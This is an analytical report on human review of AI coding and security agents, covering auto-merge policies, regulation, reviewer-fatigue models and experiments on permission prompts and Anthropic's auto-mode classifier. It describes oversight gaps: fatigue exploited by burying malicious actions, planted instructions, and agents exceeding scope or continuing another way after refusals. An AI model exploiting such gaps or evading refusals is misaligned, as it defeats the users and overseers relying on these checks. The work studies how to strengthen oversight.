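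If an agent sorts patches by risk, it will probably misjudge the risk of any patch it has misunderstood. A company can instead sort patches by which files they change, but a file's name may not show everywhere its code is used. For example, a small function that removes spaces from text could serve both the invoice search and the password box. The company therefore needs someone to maintain an up-to-date record of which code the login page depends on.

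### Narrow classes of fixes merge automatically

A known flaw stays open while its fix waits for review. According to a Verizon report cited by Help Net Security, the median time to fully resolve a critical vulnerability is 43 days. Review is only one cause of that delay, but it may be avoidable for routine repairs.

Software also suits automatic acceptance better than many other kinds of work. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* notes that programs can check software and that errors usually surface quickly, whereas legal work needs a qualified person to assess the result. If a company has made the same repair a hundred times, has good tests for it and can reverse it in minutes, a person can approve a rule for accepting that repair once instead of approving each new patch. GitHub's Marcelo Oliveira told Help Net Security that a team should expand its use of the company's repair agent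 when serious exposure has fallen without unacceptable new faults, not merely because the agent can produce more patches.

The policy depends heavily on the later audit. Suppose an agent merges 200 patches in a month, two of them are bad, and an engineer reads a random 20. The sample has about a 19% chance of including at least one bad patch. An audit of this size could reveal a frequent mistake over several months, but it would usually miss a rare one. Automatically merging library updates is also dangerous because an attacker who takes over a library can publish a malicious version that passes every test.

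The accounting company could combine these policies by merging minor updates to internal tools automatically, having the page's owner approve the invoice patch, and requiring two approvals for the login patch. Reviewing every patch makes the most sense when the tests are poor or the company has no record of its agent's mistakes. Automatic merging makes more sense after people have reviewed many patches of the same kind and found almost nothing wrong.

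### Voluntary guidance

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of security risks. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduced its list for AI agents in December 2025. The list also applies to AppSec agents, but it is not binding. One entry, "Human-Agent Trust Exploitation", concerns confident, polished explanations that lead people to approve harmful actions. A pull request in which an agent explains why its patch is safe could have this effect. OWASP's remedies include multi-step approval before risky actions, which gives tired reviewers more to approve.

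The Secure Software Development Framework from NIST, the American standards agency, covers software development in general, so it also applies to code that an agent writes. The current final version dates from 2022. Organisations that follow it define who is responsible for security tasks, and decide whether a person reads the code, a tool analyses it, or both. The framework is voluntary unless a contract requires it. According to TechInformed's *Seven in 10 firms see AI code flaws in production*, NIST's separate guidance on combining development, security and operations advises that AI-assisted changes should get review comparable to that for changes by people. A company could still merge routine AI-assisted updates automatically if it already allows this for employees' routine updates.

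Singapore's framework is voluntary too. The law firm CMS calls it a "best-practice guide" in *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*. The first version appeared in January 2026, and IMDA published version 1.5 in May. The framework addresses any organisation that deploys agents, which would include the accounting company.

IMDA gives more detail than the others on the quality of approval. Requests should be short and make the risk clear, and a reviewer might have to write a justification before approving a high-risk action. If no reviewer is available, the system should refuse the action. IMDA also suggests measuring how often reviewers reject or change the agent's work and how long they take. Few rejections or very quick approvals may mean that reviewers have stopped reading, or that the agent is good and the patches are simple. To tell the difference,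 a company could have someone re-read a sample of approved patches or add a few known faults to see whether reviewers catch them, but both methods add review work.

Tencent's coding agent shows how a product might apply this advice. It explains complicated commands in plain language before asking for consent. Permission to edit files lasts for one session, but permission to run a command can become permanent for a project. This reduces repeated prompts, and a monitor can ask again if a later command looks suspicious. But a reviewer who relies on the plain-language explanation is trusting the agent's own account, which is the risk OWASP's entry describes.

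### EU law

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is binding only for AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, reject or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

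These duties were due to apply from August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law has moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

An AppSec agent that repairs accounting software would not normally count as high-risk. The Act's high-risk list includes safety components of critical infrastructure, but an explanatory recital excludes components that serve only cybersecurity. The agent could count as high-risk if the company also used it to rate its developers' performance, since the list covers systems that evaluate workers.

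The EU Cyber Resilience Act is more likely to affect AppSec work. It applies to manufacturers that sell software or connected devices in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, they have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, and to send a fuller notice within 72 hours. Most other duties, including regular security testing and fixing flaws without delay, begin on 11 December 2027. If the accounting company sells a program that customers install, the Act covers both the program and the company's servers that it needs. The Act generally does not cover a service that customers use only through a browser.

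The Act puts these duties on the manufacturer whether a person or an agent writes the patch. It doesn't require a person to approve each patch. A vendor that sells an AppSec agent as installable software also has duties for that product.

Under the Act, a manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component, including an open-source one, must report it to whoever maintains the component and share any fix it has developed. This duty applies to every manufacturer whose agent finds the same flaw, so it could increase the load on volunteer maintainers. Volunteers who don't sell their software have no manufacturer's duties, but they still have to read the reports.

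### What security leaders and developers say

ArmorCode surveyed 200 senior security and technology leaders, most of them at companies with at least 10,000 employees. Forty percent chose the amount of AI-generated code awaiting human review as their main software security challenge. Respondents could choose only one answer from a short list, as Help Net Security points out, so the survey doesn't show whether the other 60% had a serious review backlog.

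In the same survey, 44% of respondents said the change they most needed was a tiered strategy for AI-assisted flaw discovery. The most common worry was a flood of alerts without enough context, such as whether an attacker could reach the affected system or who should fix it. ArmorCode sells products for organising and prioritising findings, so it has an interest in both results.

Other vendors report similar complaints. CIO Dive describes a ProjectDiscovery survey of 200 security professionals, in which only 38% said they were keeping up well with the growing volume of code to review. Black Duck found that 52% of teams considered manual review a bottleneck with AI-generated code, and nearly the same share named security testing. In that survey, AI coding assistants saved developers an average of eight hours a week, but these results don't show whether reviewers elsewhere in the company spent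 those hours checking the code. Both companies sell security tools, and the figures are based on respondents' impressions.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 about how they decide on permission requests from coding agents. They then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the detailed questions on permissions. Participants were volunteers recruited through professional contacts and social media, and they described their own behaviour. The study covers coding agents in general, not AppSec agents specifically.

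About 48% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. A third admitted they had become less careful over time, and the researchers suspect the true share is higher. One interviewee called careful reading "exhausting". Another said that clicking something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of a faster tool.

People ignored some requests more than others. About 77% looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% did so for unexpected requests. Nearly all were more willing to grant read-only access, while 56% said they would never grant an agent full administrator access. Developers therefore already sort requests by risk in their heads, and a written policy could make this more consistent.

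Time pressure can override that sorting. One interviewee with three hours to deliver a piece of work said he would read nothing and release the code if it worked in a test. That approach would let the O'Brien defect through. About 42% of respondents said they sometimes skip or only partly read the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. Yet 58% wanted a lasting record of what the agent had done. Salerno and colleagues conclude that tools should make important actions easier to find instead of simply showing more.

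They also warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a preference. If a developer clicks "allow" 30 times because a deadline is near, a system that learns from those clicks may stop asking and treat a tired developer's approvals as standing permission. Refusals can be just as hard to interpret. After one interviewee rejected several requests, the agent stopped asking and continued another way. He could not tell whether it was still staying within the limits he had tried to set.

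### Accountability for a bad patch

Suppose the crude invoice repair reaches customers and a firm misses a payment because it can't find O'Brien's invoice. The agent wrote the faulty repair, the page's owner approved it, the security team switched on the agent, and a vendor supplied the agent.

Help Net Security asked Oliveira who is responsible when an AI patch closes one flaw and opens another. He said GitHub is accountable for the quality of the fixes it suggests, while customers decide what to merge, as with any code change. He did not say what GitHub would owe a customer after a bad fix. In practice, the customer's reviewer makes the final decision and the customer deals with the consequences.

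Companies also disagree about which of their teams to blame for a problem with AI-generated code. In a survey by the security vendor Aikido, described in Help Net Security's *When AI writes code, humans clean up the mess*, over half of respondents would blame the security team, and many pointed to the developers who produced or merged the code. If developers approve the patches but the security team gets the blame, the people with the most reason to be careful may never see the code.

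A company can reduce this confusion by making whoever takes a decision responsible for it. The page's owner is responsible for accepting the invoice patch, and the security team is responsible for the agent's scope. When patches merge automatically, nobody accepts them individually, so the company has to assign responsibility another way. The accounting firm PwC Singapore, another of IMDA's cases, gives its report-writing agent a "use case owner" who remains accountable for how the company uses it. For automatically merged patches, the equivalent would be the person who approved the merging rule, who would also have to make sure the audits happen.

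A named reviewer also needs time to do the work. An engineer who must approve 40 patches by Friday may be formally responsible for all of them, but the manager who set the deadline decided how much attention each could get.

### Loss of skill

Help Net Security also asked whether an organisation loses knowledge when junior developers never repair an injection flaw themselves. Oliveira answered that developers learn from the explanations that come with the suggested fixes. He said several large customers had reported fewer similar flaws over time, but gave no figures. The decline could also mean that tools caught more mistakes before anyone counted them.

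IMDA expects skills to decline because agents take over the simple tasks on which new employees usually learn. It warns that staff may then be unable to do critical work when an agent fails. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Balepur and colleagues in which students using coding agents completed more of their initial tasks but understood the code less well. Professional developers may respond differently, especially if they already know how to write the code.

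As a remedy, IMDA recommends identifying the core skills of each job and giving people enough training and practical work to maintain those skills. At the accounting company, a junior developer might write one in ten injection repairs by hand before seeing the agent's version. This would use some of the time the agent had saved, and a senior engineer would also have to review the junior developer's patch.

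## Models of a reviewer with limited attention

Every policy for assigning reviewers relies on people noticing what is wrong with the work they read. Reviewers can quickly end up with more work than they can read well, and several researchers have modeled what happens then.

### A filter and ten times as much scanning

Suppose a scanner checks 10,000 places in a company's code, such as database calls, and 100 of them contain a real flaw. It catches 90% of the real flaws and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900 places. That produces 90 true findings and 495 false ones, so only about 15% of the 585 findings are real, because harmless code is so much more common than flawed code.

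The company then adds a filter, perhaps an agent that tries to reproduce each flaw. The filter keeps 95% of the true findings and removes 90% of the false ones. These rates are also invented, though tests of automated triage have measured real ones. About 135 findings remain, and 63% of them are real. At ten minutes per finding, the review takes about 23 hours instead of 98.

The filter discards four or five real flaws, on top of the ten that the scanner missed. Only 1% of the 450 discarded findings are real, so a small audit would usually miss the real flaws among them.

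The filter leaves 23% of the original findings, so scanning a little over four times as much code brings reviewers back to their original workload. With ten times as much scanning, they get about 1,350 findings, up from the original 585, and need 225 hours to review them. If the extra code is equally flawed, about 855 of those findings are real, so the work is useful, but reviewers have more than twice as much of it as they did before the company bought the filter.

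The extra code may also contain fewer flaws. If only 10 of 10,000 places were flawed, the same scanner and filter would pass on about 9 real findings and 50 false ones. Only 15% would be real, as in the first case without a filter. This share also falls as a company fixes its old flaws, so a filter can seem to get worse because the code has improved.

### Turan's model of a tiring reviewer

Counting hours treats the last finding of the day as if someone read it as carefully as the first. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a person who approves a coding agent's actions and becomes less reliable as the reviews add up:

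r(l) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, l − C))

Here l is the number of reviews the person has done, C is the person's capacity, and r(l) is the chance of catching a dangerous action. Up to C reviews, the person catches every dangerous action. Each review after that lowers the chance by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. With C = 25, r(l) is 50% at review 50 and 20% at review 65.

Turan combined this formula with a real automatic guard. The guard used fixed rules for clear cases and a language model for the rest, and scored each proposed action's risk from 0 to 100. Actions that scored below a chosen threshold ran automatically, and the guard escalated the others to the simulated reviewer. A low threshold therefore tires the reviewer, while a high one lets the guard's mistakes run without review.

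Turan labelled the 125 actions in the test set by hand: 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions that should be blocked. In the table, "dangerous" means the 83 actions that needed approval or should be blocked. Many of the 125 were deliberately hard. Some hid a destructive command in encoded text, and others looked alarming but only deleted files that the developer could download again.

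| Reviewer's capacity (C) | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At every reviewer capacity, escalating all actions was worse than escalating about two-thirds of them. But letting 42% of dangerous actions through is hardly safe either. In the same model, five people each reviewing 25 of the 125 actions would miss nothing, so a company could also add reviewers.

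The order of the queue also matters. With C = 25 and everything escalated, the formula implies that 37% of the 83 dangerous actions would get through if they all came first, and 74% if they all came last. An agent that needs permission for its next step can't wait while someone sorts its requests, but a security team can put the most worrying findings at the top of a triage queue.

An attacker could exploit a reviewer who tires by burying one malicious action among harmless ones. Turan simulated this with C = 25. When the guard escalated 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless ones were enough to give the attack a 40% chance of success. When it escalated 26%, the attack always failed with fewer than about 100 harmless actions. The second result holds only if the guard escalates the malicious action itself, which becomes less likely as the threshold rises.

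### How much the result depends on the curve

Turan assumed the fatigue curve and did not measure it in people. The finding that a system can escalate too much follows from that assumption. If C were 125, the simulated reviewer would catch everything and full escalation would be the safest policy. Turan acknowledges this and presents the simulation as a reason to run a human study.

The labels are also uncertain because they are one person's judgments. To measure how far reviewers agree, Turan had a language model label the actions as three personas, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. The cautious persona labeled 45 actions safe, and the pragmatic one labeled 87 safe. Agreement among the three, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. This suggests that "dangerous" depends partly on how much risk someone accepts,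 but three AI personas can't show how much human reviewers would disagree.

The formula also leaves out part of what people mean by alert fatigue. Fatigue depends only on the number of reviews, so 50 real flaws tire the reviewer as much as 50 false alarms. A filter helps in this model only by shortening the queue, although a higher share of real findings might also keep people attentive.

Even so, the formula is useful for estimating how much a filter helps. Suppose one person with C = 25 reads all 585 findings from the earlier example in a single run, with the real flaws spread evenly. The formula predicts that this person will recognise about 23 of the 90 real flaws. With the filter, the same person reads 135 findings and is predicted to recognise about 40, even though the filter has discarded four or five real flaws. If the person instead reads 25 findings a day and starts fresh each morning,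 they find all 90 flaws in 24 working days without the filter. With it, they finish in 6 days but miss the four or five flaws it discarded.

### Deciding when to ask a tired person

Turan took the idea of a reviewer who tires from research on "learning to defer", in which a system learns which cases to decide itself and which to pass to a person. Most of this research treats the person's accuracy as fixed. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) introduced FALCON, a method that lets accuracy vary, in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*. Their simulated expert's accuracy rises to a peak during a short warm-up, then falls along an S-shaped curve to a minimum.

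FALCON counts the cases it has passed to the person and uses both this count and the new case to choose who decides. Only these cases use up the person's attention in the model, so passing on an easy case now leaves less attention for a hard one later. The system learns by trial and error, with a reward for each correct decision and a penalty if the person's share of the cases falls outside an agreed range. The count resets to zero between sessions to represent a night's sleep, but the model includes no recovery during a session.

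Zhang and colleagues tested FALCON on four sets of images, including slides of colon tissue. They averaged accuracy over all the ways of splitting the cases between the AI and the person, and FALCON beat the best competing method by 0.9 to 3 percentage points. When the simulated experts stayed accurate throughout, dividing the work had no clear advantage over giving it all to the AI or all to the expert, so the benefit depends on how much people tire.

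One test used a curve based on radiologists, whose rate of spotting problems on mammograms fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. This decline is much gentler than Turan's and would change the advice. If reviewers of the 125 actions declined at that rate, skipping one review would help them catch, on average, at most 0.1 more dangerous actions later in the queue. Skipping would therefore be worthwhile only if the action had less than about a one in seven chance of being dangerous. Experiments on people approving an agent's actions are a better guide to the right curve, because reading mammograms is a different job from approving commands.

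A company may not know its reviewers' accuracy curve in advance. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) trained a system on records of when a person had been right or wrong, without assuming the curve's shape. They based their simulated experts on three people whose accuracy had changed as they labelled everyday images. The system was 0.9 to 3.3 points more accurate than one that ignored time. When the researchers replayed the three people's actual answers, the gains were similar, though the smallest was within the margin of error.

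Most of the gain came from the pattern learned in training. Withholding all feedback on whether the person's latest answers were correct reduced the gain by at most 0.36 points. Feedback mattered more when the person suddenly did worse than usual. However, the system receives feedback only on the cases it passes to the person, so if it passes on few, it may not detect that the person has recovered. Mou and colleagues also tested feedback delayed by ten images, but a company may take months to discover that someone approved a bad patch, and may never discover it if the defect is silent.

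When the person is tired, both methods let the AI decide. That makes sense for sorting images, which needs an immediate answer. If an agent tries to alter the live database at the end of a long day, the company can also hold the change until morning, an option neither method includes.

### Dividing work among several reviewers

A team needs to decide which reviewer gets each case, as well as when to ask for a review. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) proposed a method for this, DeCCaF, in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*. One model estimates the right answer, and a second estimates how likely each reviewer is to get that case right. An optimiser then assigns the whole batch to minimise the expected cost of errors without exceeding any reviewer's workload limit. Managers can change the limits from day to day, for example when someone is on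 leave.

Suppose the accounting company has a login patch and a search patch, and two engineers who can each review one. Anna judges 95% of login patches and 90% of search patches correctly, while Ben manages 70% and 85%. Anna is better at both, so without limits she would get both. If a mistake on login does ten times as much harm as one on search, giving Anna the login patch and Ben the search patch results in an expected harm of 0.65 units, where one unit is the harm from a search mistake. Swapping the patches raises it to 3.1.

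Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on simulated fraud alerts with teams of nine synthetic analysts. It reduced the cost of wrong decisions by 8.4% on average compared with simpler methods. DeCCaF can learn from records in which only one person decided each case, whereas some earlier methods needed every reviewer's opinion on every case. That suits software companies, which seldom ask the whole team to judge the same patch.

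Capacity means something different in DeCCaF than in Turan's model. DeCCaF's analysts are as accurate on their last case as on their first and stop when they reach their limit, so someone must already know where to set it. The analysts are synthetic because real records are scarce. Alves (2023) found no public dataset that recorded how real analysts and algorithms share this work, so *FiFAR* provides one with 50 simulated fraud analysts.

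### How much review a system needs

Instead of asking how much review people can handle, a company can set a level of reliability and work out how much review it requires. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, offer a procedure for this. An agent finishes each case and states how confident it is. The company accepts results above a confidence threshold and sends the rest to a person. The reliability of the whole arrangement is then:

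R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

Here c is the share of cases accepted without review, a is the share of those that are correct, and h is the share of reviewed cases that the person gets right. The company uses half of its test cases to pick the threshold that needs the least review, then uses the other half to check that reliability reaches the target, with a margin for chance.

Chatrath and colleagues applied this to 16 AI systems and 750 audits of patient records, each with a known correct verdict. They assumed that human reviewers would get 90% of cases right, rather than having people review them. The table compares two systems at a target of 76%. The column for accepted cases is calculated from the published figures and the formula.

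| System | Correct with no review | Cases sent to a person | Correct among accepted cases | Lowest reviewer accuracy that still meets the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 84% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 78% | 80.5% |

The two systems are about equally accurate alone, but GPT-5.4 needs a third more human review because its stated confidence predicts its mistakes less well. Another system, Gemini 3.1 Pro, used only five different confidence values, and the procedure could meet the target only by sending every case to a person. GitLab's agent attaches a confidence score to its merge requests, and a company could use the same test to decide whether to rely on that score.

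The last column matters most for a tired team. If reviewers get 75% of cases right instead of 90%, the arrangement with Claude Sonnet 5 still meets the target, but the one with GPT-5.4 doesn't. Claude Sonnet 5 would send 111 of the 375 cases in the second half to a person. Someone who read them all in one run, with accuracy declining as in Turan's model with C = 25, would average 52%, too low for either arrangement to meet the target. The assumed 90% also limits overall accuracy, because the accepted work was never more accurate than that. At a target of 85%, every system had to send more than 90% of its cases to people.

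### What a company would have to measure

To use these models for its own reviewers, a company would need to know:

- how many findings, permission requests and patches each person reviews in one sitting, and how long a sound decision takes;
- what share of findings are real, both among those the filter passes on and among those it discards;
- how often reviewers catch a real problem early in a sitting, late in a sitting and after a break;
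- which reviewers are good at which kinds of code;
- whether the agent's risk or confidence scores separate its good work from its bad work;
- how much worse a missed danger is than a false alarm.

The last of these is partly a business judgment. Turan treated letting through an action that should be blocked as 50 times as bad as a false alarm, and a lower ratio would favour escalating less.

Reviewer reliability is the hardest to measure, because the company must already know which patches are faulty. It could plant known faults among ordinary patches and compare the share that reviewers catch at the start and end of the day. To distinguish a 90% catch rate from a 70% one with reasonable confidence, it would need about 60 planted faults at each time, or 120 in all. A small team would have to collect these results over months or combine those of several reviewers, which would hide the differences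 between reviewers.

Such records would show when each employee makes mistakes, and a manager could use them to judge staff. Mou and colleagues recommend using them only to decide who gets a case. They also want experts to be able to overrule the system, because it takes over more decisions when it rates a person as unreliable, and that rating may be wrong.

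## Experiments on approving an agent's actions

Turan had to assume how often a tired reviewer catches a dangerous action, but several studies in 2026 measured how people respond to an agent's requests. The largest, reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), compared people to auto mode, a setting in which a second model approves or blocks the agent's actions in place of the user. Anthropic published the results in August to support making auto mode the default for most customers. By 12 November, it was the default for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

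### How auto mode decides

Many of the agent's actions never reach the second model. Auto mode lets the agent read and search files, and use any tool the user has specifically allowed. It also lets the agent edit files inside the project folder, because people can review those edits later. It suspends very broad permissions, such as one to run any Python program, because such a program could do almost anything.

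The second model, called the classifier, judges the remaining actions, including most commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project. It first makes a quick decision to allow or block the action, leaning towards blocking. If it decides to block, it reconsiders with more careful reasoning. Anthropic gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's actions but withholds the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't argue for a bad decision. Anthropic also withholds web pages and other material the agent has read, because they may contain planted instructions.

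After a block, the agent receives the reason and either tries a safer method or asks the user, so most blocks don't interrupt the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval, or ends the session if no user is present.

Users and companies can also reserve decisions for a person. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that an "ask" rule prompts the user even in auto mode, while a "deny" rule blocks the action in every mode. The accounting company could therefore require consent for any command that accesses the live database, or forbid such commands. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* adds that a company can tell the classifier which code repositories and web domains to trust.

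Anthropic tested an earlier version of the classifier on 10,000 actions by its employees' agents, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of the safe ones. It also let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated a vague request as consent. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history.

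### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command did not run even if the tester approved it.

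The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%), while auto mode stopped 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often one stopped a command that the other allowed, and the remaining figures in the table can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode stopped it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
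| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Having the testers check every command that auto mode allowed would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%. They stopped 15% of the dangerous commands that auto mode also stopped, but only 5% of those it allowed.

Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They were missing most of these commands from the start, although the later decline looks like approval fatigue. Turan's simulated reviewer catches everything at first and never falls below 20%, but these testers started below 20%. If they had all kept to the early rate throughout, they would have stopped about 179 commands instead of 143. Sending them fewer prompts would have helped only a little unless they also read each one more carefully. Perhaps some testers had already learned to click through prompts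 in their ordinary work.

The size of the decline is also uncertain. Anthropic doesn't say how many testers saw 50 prompts before the dangerous one, or whether it chose the dangerous prompt's position at random. If people who approve quickly also get through more prompts, part of the drop reflects differences between people rather than fatigue. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of developers published in November, suggests that people review less closely as requests mount, but still leaves this as a hypothesis for others to test.

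### How far to trust the comparison

Anthropic sells Claude Code and was defending a change to it. Its article does not list the dangerous commands, so readers can't judge whether they were a kind the classifier handles especially well.

The testers also had little to lose, because they weren't working on their own code. A developer who could lose a week's work might read more closely. Knowing about the evaluation could have made the testers more careful, or led them to assume that nothing in the test environment mattered. The 13.6% figure is good evidence that people can approve an obviously dangerous command, but a poor estimate of how often a company's own engineers would.

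The experiment also did not measure how many safe actions auto mode would have wrongly blocked, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The earlier figure of 0.4% makes it unlikely that auto mode's score came from blocking too much, but that figure comes from another version of the classifier and from ordinary work at Anthropic.

Auto mode is also being compared with people who click through prompts. In its engineering article, Anthropic calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully, and the company still advises people to check high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

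In a blog post, Willison (2026) accepts that Anthropic's auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands and asks for more independent confirmation. He describes a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download a second, malicious package before it runs the tests, and doubts that any version of auto mode could stop this. Anthropic commissioned an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to test planted instructions, and none of its 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of such attacks succeeded against the same models with the permission checks switched off, so the result shows little about what auto mode adds.

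Two independent tests found larger gaps in auto mode. *Measuring the Permission Gate* gave it deliberately ambiguous tasks and found a much higher miss rate than Anthropic had reported, partly because edits to project files skip the classifier. In *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) replayed 50 real sessions by six developers. The sessions contained 291 actions that went beyond what the user had previously allowed, and auto mode stopped six of them. In one session, an agent working on project A deleted a folder belonging to project B. Li and colleagues don't regard the misses as a defect in auto mode, which checks whether an action is risky in itself, not whether it exceeds an earlier permission. They also defined what counted as a violation and were promoting a rival system. Even so, auto mode may not keep an agent within the narrow scope a company intends.

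### What usage records add

Anthropic also published data from customers' ordinary use of Claude Code. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, but this doesn't show how well they review, because most requests are probably safe and a careful person would approve nearly all of them. Users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting a task. They may reject a plan because they dislike the design rather than because it is dangerous, but the difference between the two rates suggests that people engage more when they judge a whole task described in ordinary language than when they judge a single command.

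Many users have also switched off most or all of the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. Auto mode gives users in those sessions a check they would not otherwise have.

Anthropic then had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, judging how serious any harm was and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

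These percentages are hard to interpret because Anthropic did not assign users to a mode, and people might choose manual approval for riskier work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't give the flagging rates. If the safety system flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, the published rates would imply 63 harmful sessions per 100,000 in manual mode and 72 in auto mode, which would reverse the ranking.

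Its article also says that users of auto mode at companies that have adopted it complete about 25% more pull requests. The difference may arise because keen users adopt new features sooner. But if auto mode causes the increase, a maintainer who used to review 40 patches a week would get 50, and the time saved on permission prompts would be spent reviewing finished code.

### Approving everyday actions

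*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a smaller experiment, with no vendor involvement, on 113 people from outside the software industry. Each person supervised a simulated assistant through the same 18 actions during a day of email and travel. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

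One group approved or refused every action and stopped about 60% of the unrequested ones, doing far better than Anthropic's testers. They saw only 18 prompts, each describing the action's effect in plain language. But some of the unrequested actions were mild, and people disagreed about them. In this group, 88% approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, and 21% approved a public post saying the user was travelling.

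For a second group, a model approved eight harmless actions and sent the other ten to the user. Those ten included all seven unrequested actions, which people approved 46% of the time. This stopped only about half of the overreach because users could still approve the actions they were sent. Claude Code's auto mode, by contrast, normally blocks the actions it flags.

The last group set rules in advance by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They stopped only about 40% of the unrequested actions. After adjustment, this rate was 20 percentage points lower than when people had to approve each action separately (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). The rules cut the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but did not reliably save time once Yan included the time spent setting them.

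The main reason is that people chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which meant they had to decide later. People approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group. Only 10 of 35 people chose "never" for access to private information, even though it would have blocked nothing useful. Yan's study can't show why this group approved more of what it saw. All the groups reported feeling in control, so a company can't use its reviewers' confidence as evidence that their review works.

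### Showing the consequences of an action

An approval prompt usually describes only the next step, which may look harmless. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies full invoice records into a file and, several steps later, asks to send that file to the auditor. The auditor is allowed to receive files and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that anything is wrong.

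In a study published in November, 80 volunteers made 960 decisions about such requests and should have refused half of the requests. Each person used one of four kinds of prompt, each kind giving more help than the last.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
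| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around a summary of the consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the relevant facts. Organising those facts into a summary may not have reduced unsafe approvals any further. After adjustment, the approval rate for unsafe requests was 7.9 percentage points lower with the summary than with the log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. The summary did seem to save about five seconds per decision. For violations that depended on a chain of several steps, each group approved 7 of 30.

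Better prompts take longer to review. A hundred decisions would take about 27 minutes with the short description and 55 with the summary. To improve its prompts without adding to its reviewers' work, a company would have to halve the number of requests.

The balance also changes when dangerous requests are rare. If 10 of 1,000 requests were unsafe and the rates in the table still held, people would approve about 5.5 of them with the short description and 2.4 with the summary. They would also refuse about 82 safe requests with the short description and 140 with the summary. The summary would therefore stop about three more dangerous actions but interrupt legitimate work about 58 more times. The rates might not hold, since people who rarely see a dangerous request may stop looking for one. Hossain and colleagues recruited unpaid volunteers through social media and did not register their analysis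 in advance, so the exact percentages may not be reliable.

The volunteers also saw only correct summaries. In a separate test, the software that would produce such summaries detected 107 of 120 violations. When it misses one, the reviewer gets a summary that confidently describes the action as harmless, which could encourage automation bias. When the same software blocked actions automatically, without a reviewer, the number of runs in which one agent carried out an unsafe action fell from 52 to 6 out of 120, while the number of legitimate tasks it completed fell from 104 to 100.

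### Permissions with a narrower scope

Besides giving people better information for each decision, a system can reduce the number of decisions they have to make by letting them reuse permissions. The usual "always allow" button is risky because it covers a whole tool. Someone who clicks it to allow a file search in the sales folder may also be allowing searches of every other folder on the computer.

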